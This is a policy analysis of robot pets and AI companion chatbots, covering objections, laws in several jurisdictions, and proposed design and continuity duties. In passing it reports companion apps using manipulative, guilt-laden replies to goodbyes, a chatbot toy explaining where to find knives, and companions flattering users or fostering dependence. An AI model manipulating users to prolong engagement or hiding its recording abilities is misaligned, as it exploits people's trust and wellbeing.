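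A robot dog can collect information. People discuss private matters in front of a dog because the dog cannot understand or repeat them, and they may do the same in front of a robot that looks like one. Donath warns that a robot's appearance is a poor guide to what it can hear or pass on. Danaher has argued that hiding an ability in this way is a form of betrayal, and worse than displaying an emotion the robot lacks. He is right that it is worse, because an owner loses nothing by enjoying a wagging tail she knows is programmed, but she cannot decide what to say in front of the robot if she doesn't know it is recording.

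Telling her about the microphones would solve that problem, but not the problem of price. Darling points out that someone who knows exactly what is happening might still be willing to go bankrupt over a social robot.

### Whether easy company makes human company harder

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist who has studied people's relationships with machines for decades, worries about how robots affect their owners' other relationships. For her, the question about children and robot pets is ultimately "what loving will come to mean". Donath summarises her concern as the "enticing ease" of robot company. People who get used to a robot dog that never wets the carpet, or a robot boyfriend that never forgets a birthday, may lose patience with friends and partners who are moody or late.

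A parent raises the same worry in UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026), imagining a little girl who insults a machine and always gets a polite answer. If she insulted her big sister, the sister might be hurt or hostile, or make a joke of it, and the girl might not know what to do. New America's *Your Robot Doesn't Love You Back* suggests that people could get worse at reading each other's emotions, as they do at other skills when a machine takes over.

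Darling answers by comparing robots with animals. People have lived and worked with animals for thousands of years, and she thinks those bonds have mostly added to human relationships instead of replacing them. For example, people with dogs still get married, even though a dog is easier company than a spouse in many ways.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks of affection as a fixed supply that a robot would use up. It is less reassuring to anyone who worries that robot pets are too easy to keep, because dogs need walks and vet visits. Sparrow argues that these demands are a large part of what involves people with their pets, and that they bring owners into contact with other people. Makers sell robot pets partly on the absence of such demands. Sparrow accepts that a robot pet could give people something to talk about, as robot pets did for Gillian Burns and the owners who swapped name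 cards at the Aibo café.

Looking after a robot might even be good practice in compassion. Donath imagines a child at a family gathering who is busy with a Tamagotchi, a key-ring toy that "dies" if its owner neglects it. One parent tells the child to put it away because Grandmother is real and the toy is not. Another lets the child carry on because the toy teaches responsibility. Donath has some sympathy with the second parent, since compassion may grow stronger with use.

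Philosophers disagree about whether kindness to a robot is a virtue. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, argues that treating a robot cruelly can show a vice, but that treating one kindly does not show a virtue. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, disputes this asymmetry and asks how much illusion it takes to stop kindness from being a virtue. Turkle's argument depends more on the practical question of whether children who nurse a robot become more or less patient with their brothers and sisters.

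Nobody knows how social robots affect relationships between humans. The CNRS Ethics Committee (2024), which advises France's national research organisation, called for large, long-term studies of the question. Such studies should not rely only on asking people whether they are satisfied. If Turkle is right that robots could change what people expect from love, someone could be content with less of it. Researchers could also record how often people visit friends and whether they make up after a quarrel.

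Another version of the worry concerns society rather than individual character. Sparrow complains that robot companions turn loneliness in old age into a problem families solve by buying a gadget, so the community doesn't have to do anything. Darling similarly blames a society that cares more about corporate gain than human flourishing. These complaints could be a good reason to spend public money on carers before robots, but they are a weak reason to stop someone from buying an Aibo with their own money.

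### Which objection would justify which rule

These objections are easy to run together, but they call for different evidence and different rules:

| Objection | What it depends on | What would answer it | Kind of rule it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | A false belief about what the robot feels or can do | The owner knows the truth | Honest advertising and disclosure, with extra care for people who cannot tell |
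| Exploitation | The maker's power over something the owner loves | She can refuse the maker's terms and keep a working robot | Limits on pricing, persuasion and the use of data |
| Displacement | Harm to relationships between people | Studies find no loss of human contact or social skill | Limits on how people use robots, if studies find harm |

One-sided affection does not have its own row because it harms an owner only in one of these ways. If she knows what Aibo is, pays a fair price and still sees her friends, no one should interfere just because it cannot love her.

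In 2010 a group of British experts made an early attempt at a rule that combined two of the objections. They drew up five principles of robotics as guidance, not law. The fourth is that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and that their machine nature should be transparent. Read literally, the first part applies only to deception that serves exploitation. A company that lied to nobody but charged a devoted owner ten times its costs would not break it. A care home arguably would not break it either if a resident happily mistook a robot cat for a real one and nobody took advantage of her.

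Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, asks what counts as deceptive design. In a 2006 paper, Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow considered any use of robots as companions deceptive. On that reading, the principle against deceptive design could keep every robot pet away from vulnerable people. If a visible charging socket and a plain label are enough to avoid deception, the principle would permit nearly all of them.

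Prescott also doubts that people will see a robot as a tool just because its makers are open about how it works. The experience of Aibo's owners supports his view, since many knew it was a machine and grew fond of it anyway. Openness would therefore correct owners' false beliefs about the robot without reducing the maker's influence over them.

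## What do current laws restrict, and do they reach a robot dog?

Current laws on AI companions mostly restrict machines that converse, so they largely do not cover a robot dog that barks but does not talk. New York and California regulate systems that use language, and China regulates services that imitate a person. The EU's AI Act is broad enough to cover Aibo, but it bans only conduct likely to do significant harm, and Sony does not sell the robot in Europe. A teddy bear that runs a language model is regulated much more strictly, including by a four-year ban in California on sales for children. None of these laws requires a company to repair a companion or keep it running, and only China's requires notice before a service ends.

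### New York's twelve forbidden features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill S9051B on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers generative AI systems with a "natural language interface", in writing or sound, that give "ongoing, adaptive responses". A system does not have to be sold as a companion, so a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT almost certainly counts. The law exempts internal business tools, as well as customer service and technical help systems that can't talk about anything else.

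The law bars operators from giving under-18s any of twelve features. Eight of them concern simulated feeling or companionship. A chatbot's output may not:

- suggest that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions;
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
- present its replies as personal opinions or emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
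- raise the user's emotions unprompted;
- draw on personal matters the user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
- deceive minors about its being a machine without feelings;
- simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation.

The remaining four cover the promotion of suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouragement to keep secrets, withdraw from people or avoid getting help; engagement that overrides safety guardrails; and sexual material.

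This comes close to a ban on engineered affection for minors. An operator could not lawfully offer a 17-year-old in New York anything like the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The limit on memory has less support, since the same trial found memory made little difference to attachment over a month.

The law protects users whom the operator actually knows to be minors, but an operator can't avoid it by not asking users' ages. The operator must either check by an approved method that users are adults before offering them the twelve features, or remove the features for everyone. A user's own word is enough only if she says she is a minor. Fox Rothschild, an American law firm, points out that the age-check requirement effectively makes operators responsible for establishing age.

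The attorney general enforces the law and can seek damages, court orders and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Courts can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it, and the penalties could include shutting a chatbot down, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The law's text does not give families a right to sue.

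### California's rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and already in force, has a narrower definition. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing anthropomorphic features and sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The definition excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion.

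SB 243 protects adults as well as children, but its requirements are modest. The operator must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The operator must also have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images away from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

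Nothing in SB 243 stops a chatbot from telling an adult that it loves her, as long as she knows it is a machine.

California has since passed stricter rules for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026, and its main requirements take effect on July 1, 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that let children use their chatbots must take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, praising a child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The chatbot also must not discourage breaks or ask for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

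The default settings under SB 1119 switch off lasting memory and push notifications, and limit a child to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm from certain violations can also sue, though a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

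SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, and the deletion has no delayed start date. Under California's usual rule it would take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacement duties. During those months, operators might have no duty under either law to send children break reminders. This looks like a drafting slip, and a company that stopped sending the reminders would be taking a foolish risk with its reputation.

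### The pause on chatbot toys

SB 867 is California's response to toys such as Kumma, the teddy bear that told testers where to find knives. It bans making or selling any toy that includes a companion chatbot, as defined in SB 243. Shops may not stock such toys for sale, and suppliers may not offer them to retailers.

Legislators changed the age limit at least twice. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill prohibiting sale of toys with companion chatbots* (2026) describes the January bill as covering toys for children aged 12 or younger. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) show a later limit of under 18, then under 16. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16.

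The bill passed its final votes 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It expires on January 1, 2031, but has no stated start date. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) lists it as non-urgent, so the usual start date of January 1, 2027 should apply. That fits the "4-year moratorium" in the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*. In early December, Belsky's *When a toy becomes a friend* (2026) still described the pause as upcoming.

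The ban applies to making and selling these toys, so a family that already has a talking bear can keep it. People injured by a violation can sue on the same terms as under SB 243. Moxie, which Embodied sold for children aged five to ten, would very likely fall under the ban if it were launched in California in 2027. A plush companion designed and marketed for adults would not, though SB 243's disclosure and suicide rules could still apply to its chatbot. Loona, a robot pet that can converse through ChatGPT, is harder to classify. Whether the ban covers it would depend on whether KEYi Tech designs or markets it for children's play.

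### Other American states

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York's earlier law, separate from S9051B, has required crisis protocols and regular reminders since November 5, 2025, the governor announced in *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* (Flack Broadcasting). All twelve laws require operators to disclose that users are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Most also protect minors from sexual content, emotional manipulation and tricks to keep them engaged. Connecticut's law is unusually strict because it forbids offering minors a bot that is foreseeably capable of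 specified harmful interactions. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest scope, covering bots that simulate "human conversation and interaction", but even that wording poorly describes a robot dog that barks.

### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules have applied since July 15, 2026. According to the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services that use AI to imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that provide continuing emotional interaction. This includes emotional care and companionship provided through text, images, sound or video. The rules don't cover customer service, work assistants or educational tools unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

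These rules restrict engineered affection for adults more directly than the American laws do. A provider must not indulge users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It also must not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service. The ban on indulgence may be hard to enforce, because it seems to require proof that someone became dependent and that their relationships suffered. The research on chatbots shows that these effects are hard to separate from existing loneliness, even in a research trial.

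The rules on leaving are much more concrete. When a user asks to exit, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This would cover the clingy replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in five companion apps. The provider must also remind users about their usage after every two hours of continuous use. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) says these reminders are for users who seem dependent, but the translated text applies them to everyone and adds a separate warning for people who show signs of dependence.

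Minors receive the most protection. Providers may not offer them a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. The rules encourage companionship services for elderly people but require providers to give them guidance and prominent warnings about risks.

Several Chinese government departments enforce the rules. Fines for serious violations, or for refusing to correct a problem, run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. Those sums are trivial for a large technology company, so the power to order a service to close matters more. In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins considers it unlikely that the rules extend to providers outside China.

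A separate Chinese standards system covers humanoid robots and other AI with a body. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes it as addressing physical safety and responsibility in the real world. A robot's ability to make its owner fond of it is a different kind of risk.

### The EU AI Act and a voluntary standard

The EU's AI Act has a much wider scope. It defines an AI system as, roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. The system does not need to converse, so a robot that recognises faces and adapts to its owner almost certainly qualifies.

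Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour, or is meant to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

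Aibo's ordinary behaviour falls well short of this. A whimper might persuade an older owner to stroke the robot for a few minutes, but that does her no harm. It could well be illegal for a robot pet to persuade a man with dementia that it would die unless he transferred his savings to its maker, even if the robot used pictures and sounds instead of speech. It is less clear whether the ban would protect a healthy but lonely 40-year-old, because loneliness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. A separate ban on manipulative techniques protects people of any age or condition, but it also requires significant harm.

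Since August 2, 2026, the Act's disclosure duty has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Most buyers probably don't need to be told this about a hard plastic dog with a charging station, but a furry robot cat for people with dementia might require disclosure because, under the Act's preamble, providers should consider the characteristics of vulnerable groups they mean to serve. The maximum fine for breaking this duty is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

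IEEE 7014, a 2024 standard from an international engineering association, sets out ethical considerations for designing systems with "emulated empathy", meaning systems that recognise, respond to or simulate emotional states. Aibo fits that description rather well, because it simulates affection and its software reacts to praise and smiles. But the standard is voluntary, and no regulator enforces it. It would bind a robot's maker only if a law or contract required compliance, for example if a hospital made it a condition of purchase.

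### Three products under the same rules

The comparison below assumes that each product is sold where the rule applies. The plush toy is for young children and holds open-ended conversations, while the chatbot is a phone app that offers an ongoing relationship.

| Rule | 2018 Aibo | Plush toy running a language model | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B, from January 2027 | Probably outside | Covered | Covered |
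| California SB 243, and SB 1119 from July 2027 | Almost certainly outside | Covered if it can sustain a relationship; uncertain if it remembers nothing | Covered |
| California SB 867, expected from January 2027 | Outside | Sale banned, with the same uncertainty about a toy without memory | Outside, because an app is not a toy |
| China's rules | Probably outside | Probably covered if its character is human-like | Covered |
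| EU ban on exploiting vulnerability | Covered, but ordinary displays of affection are lawful | Covered; the result depends on what it does and the likely harm | Covered; the result depends on what it does and the likely harm |
| EU disclosure duty | Covered, but the exception for obvious cases probably applies | Probably must disclose | Must disclose unless obvious |
| IEEE 7014 | Relevant but voluntary | Relevant but voluntary | Relevant but voluntary |

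These are readings of the texts, and no court appears to have tested any of them on a robot pet.

Aibo meets several parts of California's definition. It responds adaptively, has features that people readily anthropomorphise, can keep up a relationship with its owner for years, and may meet some of the owner's social needs. It falls outside the definition because its responses are dog-like and it does not converse. A lawyer could argue that it has a natural language interface, since an owner can say "I'm home" and get a greeting, but calling that greeting human-like would be a stretch.

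New York's law does not require human-like responses, so the case that Aibo falls outside it is a little weaker there. Aibo understands spoken commands and adapts to its owner over time. However, the law covers only systems that use generative AI, meaning a model that creates new content such as text or audio from patterns in its data. Sony has described Aibo as choosing and adapting its behaviour, but has not said that it generates barks or movements this way.

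New York's law might also cover Aibo because it includes any system that meets the definition of an "AI companion" in the state's earlier law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this definition refers to a system's ability to retain information about users, as Aibo does when it learns faces. But to meet the definition, a system must also ask emotional questions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. Aibo's gestures, such as tilting its head, probably do not count as asking questions.

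Whether China's rules cover a robot dog is less certain. The draft in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025) covered "products or services" that imitated human traits and interacted emotionally with people, but the final version covers only services. A robot dog is probably outside both versions because it imitates a dog, though regulators could argue that its online service provides companionship and gives it a personality much like a person's. 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules' definitions need improvement. A talking bear also looks like an animal, but it is less difficult to classify because it converses like a person.

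### Affection without words

Two products can therefore do much the same thing to a child under different rules. Once S9051B takes effect, a chatbot's operator would break the law if the chatbot told a ten-year-old in New York that it felt lonely without her. The law almost certainly does not apply to Aibo, which can whimper when she leaves the room. SB 1119 will restrict chatbots that ask a child to buy something to keep their friendship going, but Sony can still sell coins for Aibo's virtual meals.

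Leaving silent robots out makes sense for many of the dangers that concerned legislators, because Aibo cannot explain how to light a match, discuss suicide or discourage a teenager from seeing a doctor. The omission is harder to defend for the rules on simulated emotion, since a robot can simulate emotion with its eyes and tail. But the evidence that robot pets make people dependent is weak, so legislators were not necessarily wrong to leave them out.

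A software update could change Aibo's legal position. If Sony gave the robot a language model and let it hold conversations, SB 243 and S9051B would probably apply as soon as customers could use the feature, even to an Aibo bought in 2018.

Other laws restrict Aibo for reasons that have little to do with affection. Sony does not sell it in Illinois, where a biometric privacy law requires companies to get people's written consent before collecting scans of their faces. That law affects the face recognition that helps make Aibo lovable. Consumer law also prohibits false advertising, so a company could face legal action for claiming its robot has real emotions, whether or not the robot can talk.

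### Notice, repair and continued service

S9051B, SB 243, SB 867 and SB 1119 do not require companies to warn users before ending a companion, to repair it or to keep its servers running. The EU AI Act has no general duty of this kind, and Tobey and colleagues list none among the common requirements they found in the twelve state laws. A company could therefore comply with the American rules on companion chatbots and still shut its product down without warning.

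China's rules require a provider to tell users before it stops a service, or to publish an announcement promptly if advance notice is impossible. The rules do not set a minimum notice period, and they do not require refunds, an offline version or help finding a replacement. Embodied's warning that Moxie would probably stop within days might have satisfied such a rule. A separate provision lets users copy their chat records, but this would not keep the companion working.

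Several companies closed their chatbots' companion features around July 15, when the rules took effect. Tencent removed Yuanbao's on June 30, according to Sixth Tone. On July 15, Alibaba shut down Qianwen's immediately, while ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move their data to a sister app before deleting it. Other companion apps then reported an influx of users from Qianwen and Doubao. The rules, meant partly to protect people from emotional dependence, had thus contributed to some users suddenly losing their companions. Nobody appears to have measured how those users felt, or whether the three months helped.

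More general laws may fill part of the gap for physical products. EU sales law requires sellers to provide the updates that keep goods with digital features working as promised, for as long as a buyer can reasonably expect. California's repair law requires makers of many consumer electronics that wholesale for $100 or more to supply parts, tools and repair documents for seven years after they stop making a model. The California law may cover Aibo, though its definition of electronic products does not mention robot pets.

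Access to parts would have helped the engineers who had to take them from other Aibos, but it cannot keep an online service running. California's repair law might help an owner whose Aibo needs a new leg in 2030. If Sony had shut down the online service, she would have to rely mainly on her contract, and Sony's American terms allow it to change or stop network services at any time.

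## Which limits would reduce the risk, and at what cost?

Requiring makers to prepare for a companion's end offers the best value, because sudden loss is the best-documented harm and a maker can prevent much of it fairly cheaply while it still has money. Limits on how makers use an owner's affection are also inexpensive, but they matter more for chatbots than for robot dogs. Limits on how much affection a product inspires take the most away from users and have the weakest evidence behind them. Such limits are easier to defend for children than for adults.

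### Banning claims of feeling

The most direct way to weaken these bonds is to make the products less affectionate. New York will do this for under-18s from January 2027 by barring chatbots from suggesting to these users that the chatbot has emotions or a relationship with them. The rule is meant to prevent deception and dependence. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill, presents it as protection from chatbots that simulate companionship.

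The trial by Kirk and colleagues partly supports the rule. It suggests that colder chatbots would produce weaker bonds, but not that a ban would make anyone better off. Children warrant more caution, because the trial did not include any and a rare harm to a child could be very serious.

In its *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, asked New York's governor to block the bill. It argued that terms such as simulating "an interpersonal relationship" were too vague for companies to know whether they complied. It also warned that the bill would "effectively eliminate" tutoring that adapts to the pupil, along with special-education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate learners.

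The final text, in New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), supports some of this. The law bars unprompted questions about a minor's emotions, so a maths program could not ask a 14-year-old with a learning disability whether she is getting frustrated after several mistakes. It also bars the program from using what she said the week before about panicking before tests. The exemptions mention research and technical assistance but not teaching, and neither a parent nor a school can give permission.

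CCIA's claim about tutoring in general is too broad. A program could still give the girl easier fractions after she gets three wrong, and it could probably remember that she struggles with fractions, since that is hardly personal. Exempting tools that a school supervises would solve most of the problem. CCIA instead suggested protecting only children under 13, which would leave out teenagers, who use companion chatbots widely.

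Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, "What a lovely essay" could be encouragement or flattery. The wording that CCIA quoted barred flattery only when a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, but the final text bars it outright. A cautious company might remove praise altogether to avoid the penalties. The attorney general can issue regulations, and including worked examples in them would help.

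Legislators responded to some complaints. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* criticized an earlier version of the bill for letting individuals sue for punitive damages, which the final law does not allow.

A similar ban would do far more damage to robot pets, because very little of Aibo would remain if it could not look pleased or whimper. Honest advertising would deal with the deception with much less damage to the product.

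### Checking everyone's age

Any rule that protects only children requires companies to work out which users are children. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require chatbot users to create accounts and verify their ages. Ashkhen Kazaryan of The Future of Free Speech objects that this "burdens the speech and associational rights of every adult, not just minors" (quoted in Reason, 2026). Critics also say that parents should decide what their children use.

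Age limits also pose practical difficulties. Techdirt's *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026) points out that millions of Americans have no current government ID, and that some who have one will give up a service rather than hand it over. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* doubts that age limits for AI are feasible, because a company would have to assess every user and keep the data safe.

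New York's law addresses some of these objections. Companies must offer more than one way to prove age, including at least one that does not rely on government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must generally delete the information immediately after the check. The checks still inconvenience adults, and determined teenagers will sometimes get past them. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the aim is to keep sexual role play away from children, but harder to justify when it is to stop a chatbot from remembering a 17-year-old's birthday.

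Age checks also work poorly for robot pets. A shop can confirm that the buyer is an adult, but the buyer's whole family, including any children, can then use the robot.

### Pausing sales of talking toys

California's four-year pause on toys with companion chatbots stops sales altogether, so it needs no age checks. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, justifies it by pointing to toys that discuss sexually explicit topics in depth. This concern is more about what the toys say than about how fond children become of them.

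Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, argues against the pause in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026). His main objection is that researchers know very little about AI toys and will learn little more if nobody can buy them. A University of Cambridge team watched 14 young children play with one such toy. When a three-year-old told it, "I'm sad," it misheard, replied that it was a happy little bot and changed the subject. A short session can reveal a failure like that, but not how a year with the toy affects a child.

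The pause covers only California, which weakens this objection. Researchers can still study families in other states, and families in California can keep the toys they already own. Comparing children in California with children elsewhere might produce better evidence than an unrestricted market would, though parents could make the comparison less reliable by buying toys in other states.

Hinduja's other objections are stronger. The pause treats a toy that shows parents a transcript and deletes it after 90 days the same as one with no safeguards, so it gives companies no reason to build the better toy. It also doesn't cover chatbots on phones. In a national survey by Hinduja and his colleague Justin Patchin, three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those reported at least one harmful experience. The survey counted everything from inappropriate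 conversation to encouragement of self-harm as harmful, so the figure is a better guide to how common problems are than to how serious they are.

Hinduja also cites Kumma, the talking teddy bear, which no longer explained how to start a fire when it came back on sale, as proof that scrutiny works without a ban. Scrutiny worked in that case only because a consumer group happened to test the bear, which was already on sale. Compulsory testing before sale would target the danger more precisely than a pause or waiting for a scandal. The Cambridge researchers recommended something close to this: enforceable standards, tests with children and clear labels.

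### What adults would lose

Limits on affection can take away something that people value. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), from an American technology think tank, lists tutoring without judgment and a safe place to try out sides of oneself that feel too risky to show in public. These benefits are potential, and trials of companion chatbots have not shown that the average user gains much. But the law does not usually require people to prove that a hobby improves their wellbeing before they can enjoy it.

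*China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026) describes what happened when companies disabled companion features as China's new rules took effect. One user reportedly said that other people called her melodramatic when she complained about her misfortunes, and that only AI listened. Zhang, a reporter, had tried relationships with AI herself and enjoyed them as a kind of game in which her lover could be an emperor one day and a long-lost love the next. A rule strict enough to protect the user from dependence would also end the game for Zhang, who wanted something quite different from a chatbot.

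Khan and Blagrove accept that relying on something non-human can be harmless and that competent adults may choose to do it. They argue that once someone has come to depend on a companion, the right response is "continuity, and not prohibition". This sensible position still allows some limits on design, but it shifts attention to how the maker behaves after the owner has become fond of the product.

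### Limits on using affection

A maker could build a lovable robot and still face limits on what it does with that love. Four rules would cover most of the risk:

| Rule | Harm it targets | Evidence | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guilt or teasing when someone leaves | Use that the person did not want | Manipulative goodbyes kept people chatting longer in an experiment | A language model improvises, so companies cannot check every line |
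| No profit from restoring affection the maker removed | Exploiting a loss the maker caused | Users expected to mourn a changed companion less if they could go back | Running an old version costs money and may be unsafe |
| No advertising through the companion | Hidden persuasion | Indirect: a robot's approval swayed people more than factual feedback did | Advertising lets poorer people afford the product |
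| Audits of what the maker optimises for | Designs that reward overuse | Nobody has tested whether audits reduce harm | A good product and a compulsive one can both increase use |

The rule on goodbyes is the easiest to defend, because users lose almost nothing. It needs slightly different wording for robot pets, because owners may want an Aibo to look sad when they leave for work. The rule could instead forbid a robot to increase its appeals once someone has started to switch it off. The experiment in which Nao begged to stay on showed that such pleas can work.

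There is no direct evidence on charging users to restore a companion's affection. For children, California's SB 1119 will partly address this by restricting sales pitches that play on the relationship. A rule for adults could let a maker recover the cost of running the old version but not charge extra because the user is upset at losing it. The rule would need a safety exception, since a regulator may have ordered the change.

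The most concrete proposal on advertising also concerns children. Senator Ed Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act in March 2026. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that endorsed it, the bill would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and "manipulative, engagement-maximizing features". A milder rule for adults could let a maker advertise on its website or in its app's menus but not in the companion's own voice. The maker would still earn some advertising money, and the owner would know when someone was selling her something.

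An audit would examine how a company makes decisions. A company that tests two farewells on its users and keeps whichever leads to more minutes of conversation will tend to end up with the clingier one, even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. An auditor could read the records of such tests and check which measure decided the winner. California has already adopted independent audits of the risks that chatbots pose to children, Levy reports, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) found several state bills that would restrict designs that reward long conversations.

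People also spend longer with things that are good for them, so time spent does not by itself show harm. Khan and Blagrove add that their procedure for detecting attachment could also be used to produce it, so an auditor could not assume that a company measuring its users' bonds was trying to protect them. A partial answer is to require companies to ask users the next day whether they were glad they had stayed, and to compare the answers with the time they spent.

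### Duties when a companion ends

A continuity duty would address the loss that owners of early Aibos and Moxie suffered. It could include any of six requirements, each with its own weakness.

Advance notice of a shutdown gives people time to say goodbye and save what they can. It doesn't keep the companion working, and nobody has tested how much it reduces distress. A fixed minimum period would at least be clearer than China's rule, which sets none. Khan and Blagrove suggest that notice should be proportionate to how long the companion has been in use.

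Offline operation reduces the risk more, because the robot keeps working without a connection. Yang and colleagues propose building robots with full functions online, fewer on a home network, and basic play with no connection. This suits a robot pet well, since it should not need a remote computer to walk over or respond to being stroked. A talking robot might be a duller companion offline, because its language model would have to be small enough to run inside a toy.

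Spare parts and repair instructions help independent repairers such as A-Fun. But parts take up space and batteries age in storage, so a maker cannot guarantee a supply forever.

If a robot's maker releases its software, other people can run the service. But owners need technical skill or someone to help them, and a robot with a camera still needs security updates after its maker has gone. The maker may also have no right to release a language model that it rents from another company.

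Portable history means that an owner can take her companion's records elsewhere. Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already lets people obtain a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided. Khan and Blagrove argue that this covers a person's interactions with a companion, which a replacement robot would otherwise lack. The right is less useful if no other robot can read the file, and it may not cover the personality that the maker's software derived from the data.

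A planned farewell is the cheapest of the six, and the one that depends most on good design.

### Designing a goodbye

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), from the MIT Media Lab, contains the most detailed proposals for farewells. The researchers collected 307,717 readable posts from five Reddit communities about chatbots and used a language model to pick out 86,551 that might concern the end of a relationship with a chatbot. They then analysed about 800 posts by hand, stopping when two further rounds revealed nothing new.

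The larger figure is not a count of people in mourning, partly because the researchers' definition of an ending also covered cancelled subscriptions and failed payments. The model also made mistakes. In a random sample of 500 posts, the researchers found 50 about endings when they checked by hand, while the model flagged 68, 27 of them wrongly.

Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company that ran it. If an update changed its character, they believed the real companion was still there, trapped behind the new restrictions. They often tried repeatedly to recover it. One fed old conversations into a new system and, when that failed too, wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". People who regarded the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

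Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to cope best. One realised through conversations with a companion that they were transgender, found the confidence to come out, and then left because they did not want to waste that chance "by hiding in a digital space". But people who choose to leave may already be readier to do so, and each Reddit post captures only one moment, so the study can't show that controlling the ending improves recovery.

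Poonsiriwong and colleagues turned these findings into four principles, each with sample screens for an app:

- Make endings explicit, so that users are not left wondering whether the companion might come back.
- Give users room to grieve, but also help them to turn to other things.
- Present role play as practice for dealing with people, with a clear label and a visible exit button.
- Encourage users to contact people they know, for instance by helping them write to a friend.

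The companion on the screens is a cloud, which people expect to drift away. When the user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests that it may be time to finish, and the cloud tells her that she will keep the skills she has practised. The researchers recommend that companies assess the emotional effects of an update before releasing it, run the old and new models side by side for a while, and add a "sunset mode" in which the companion itself acknowledges the coming change.

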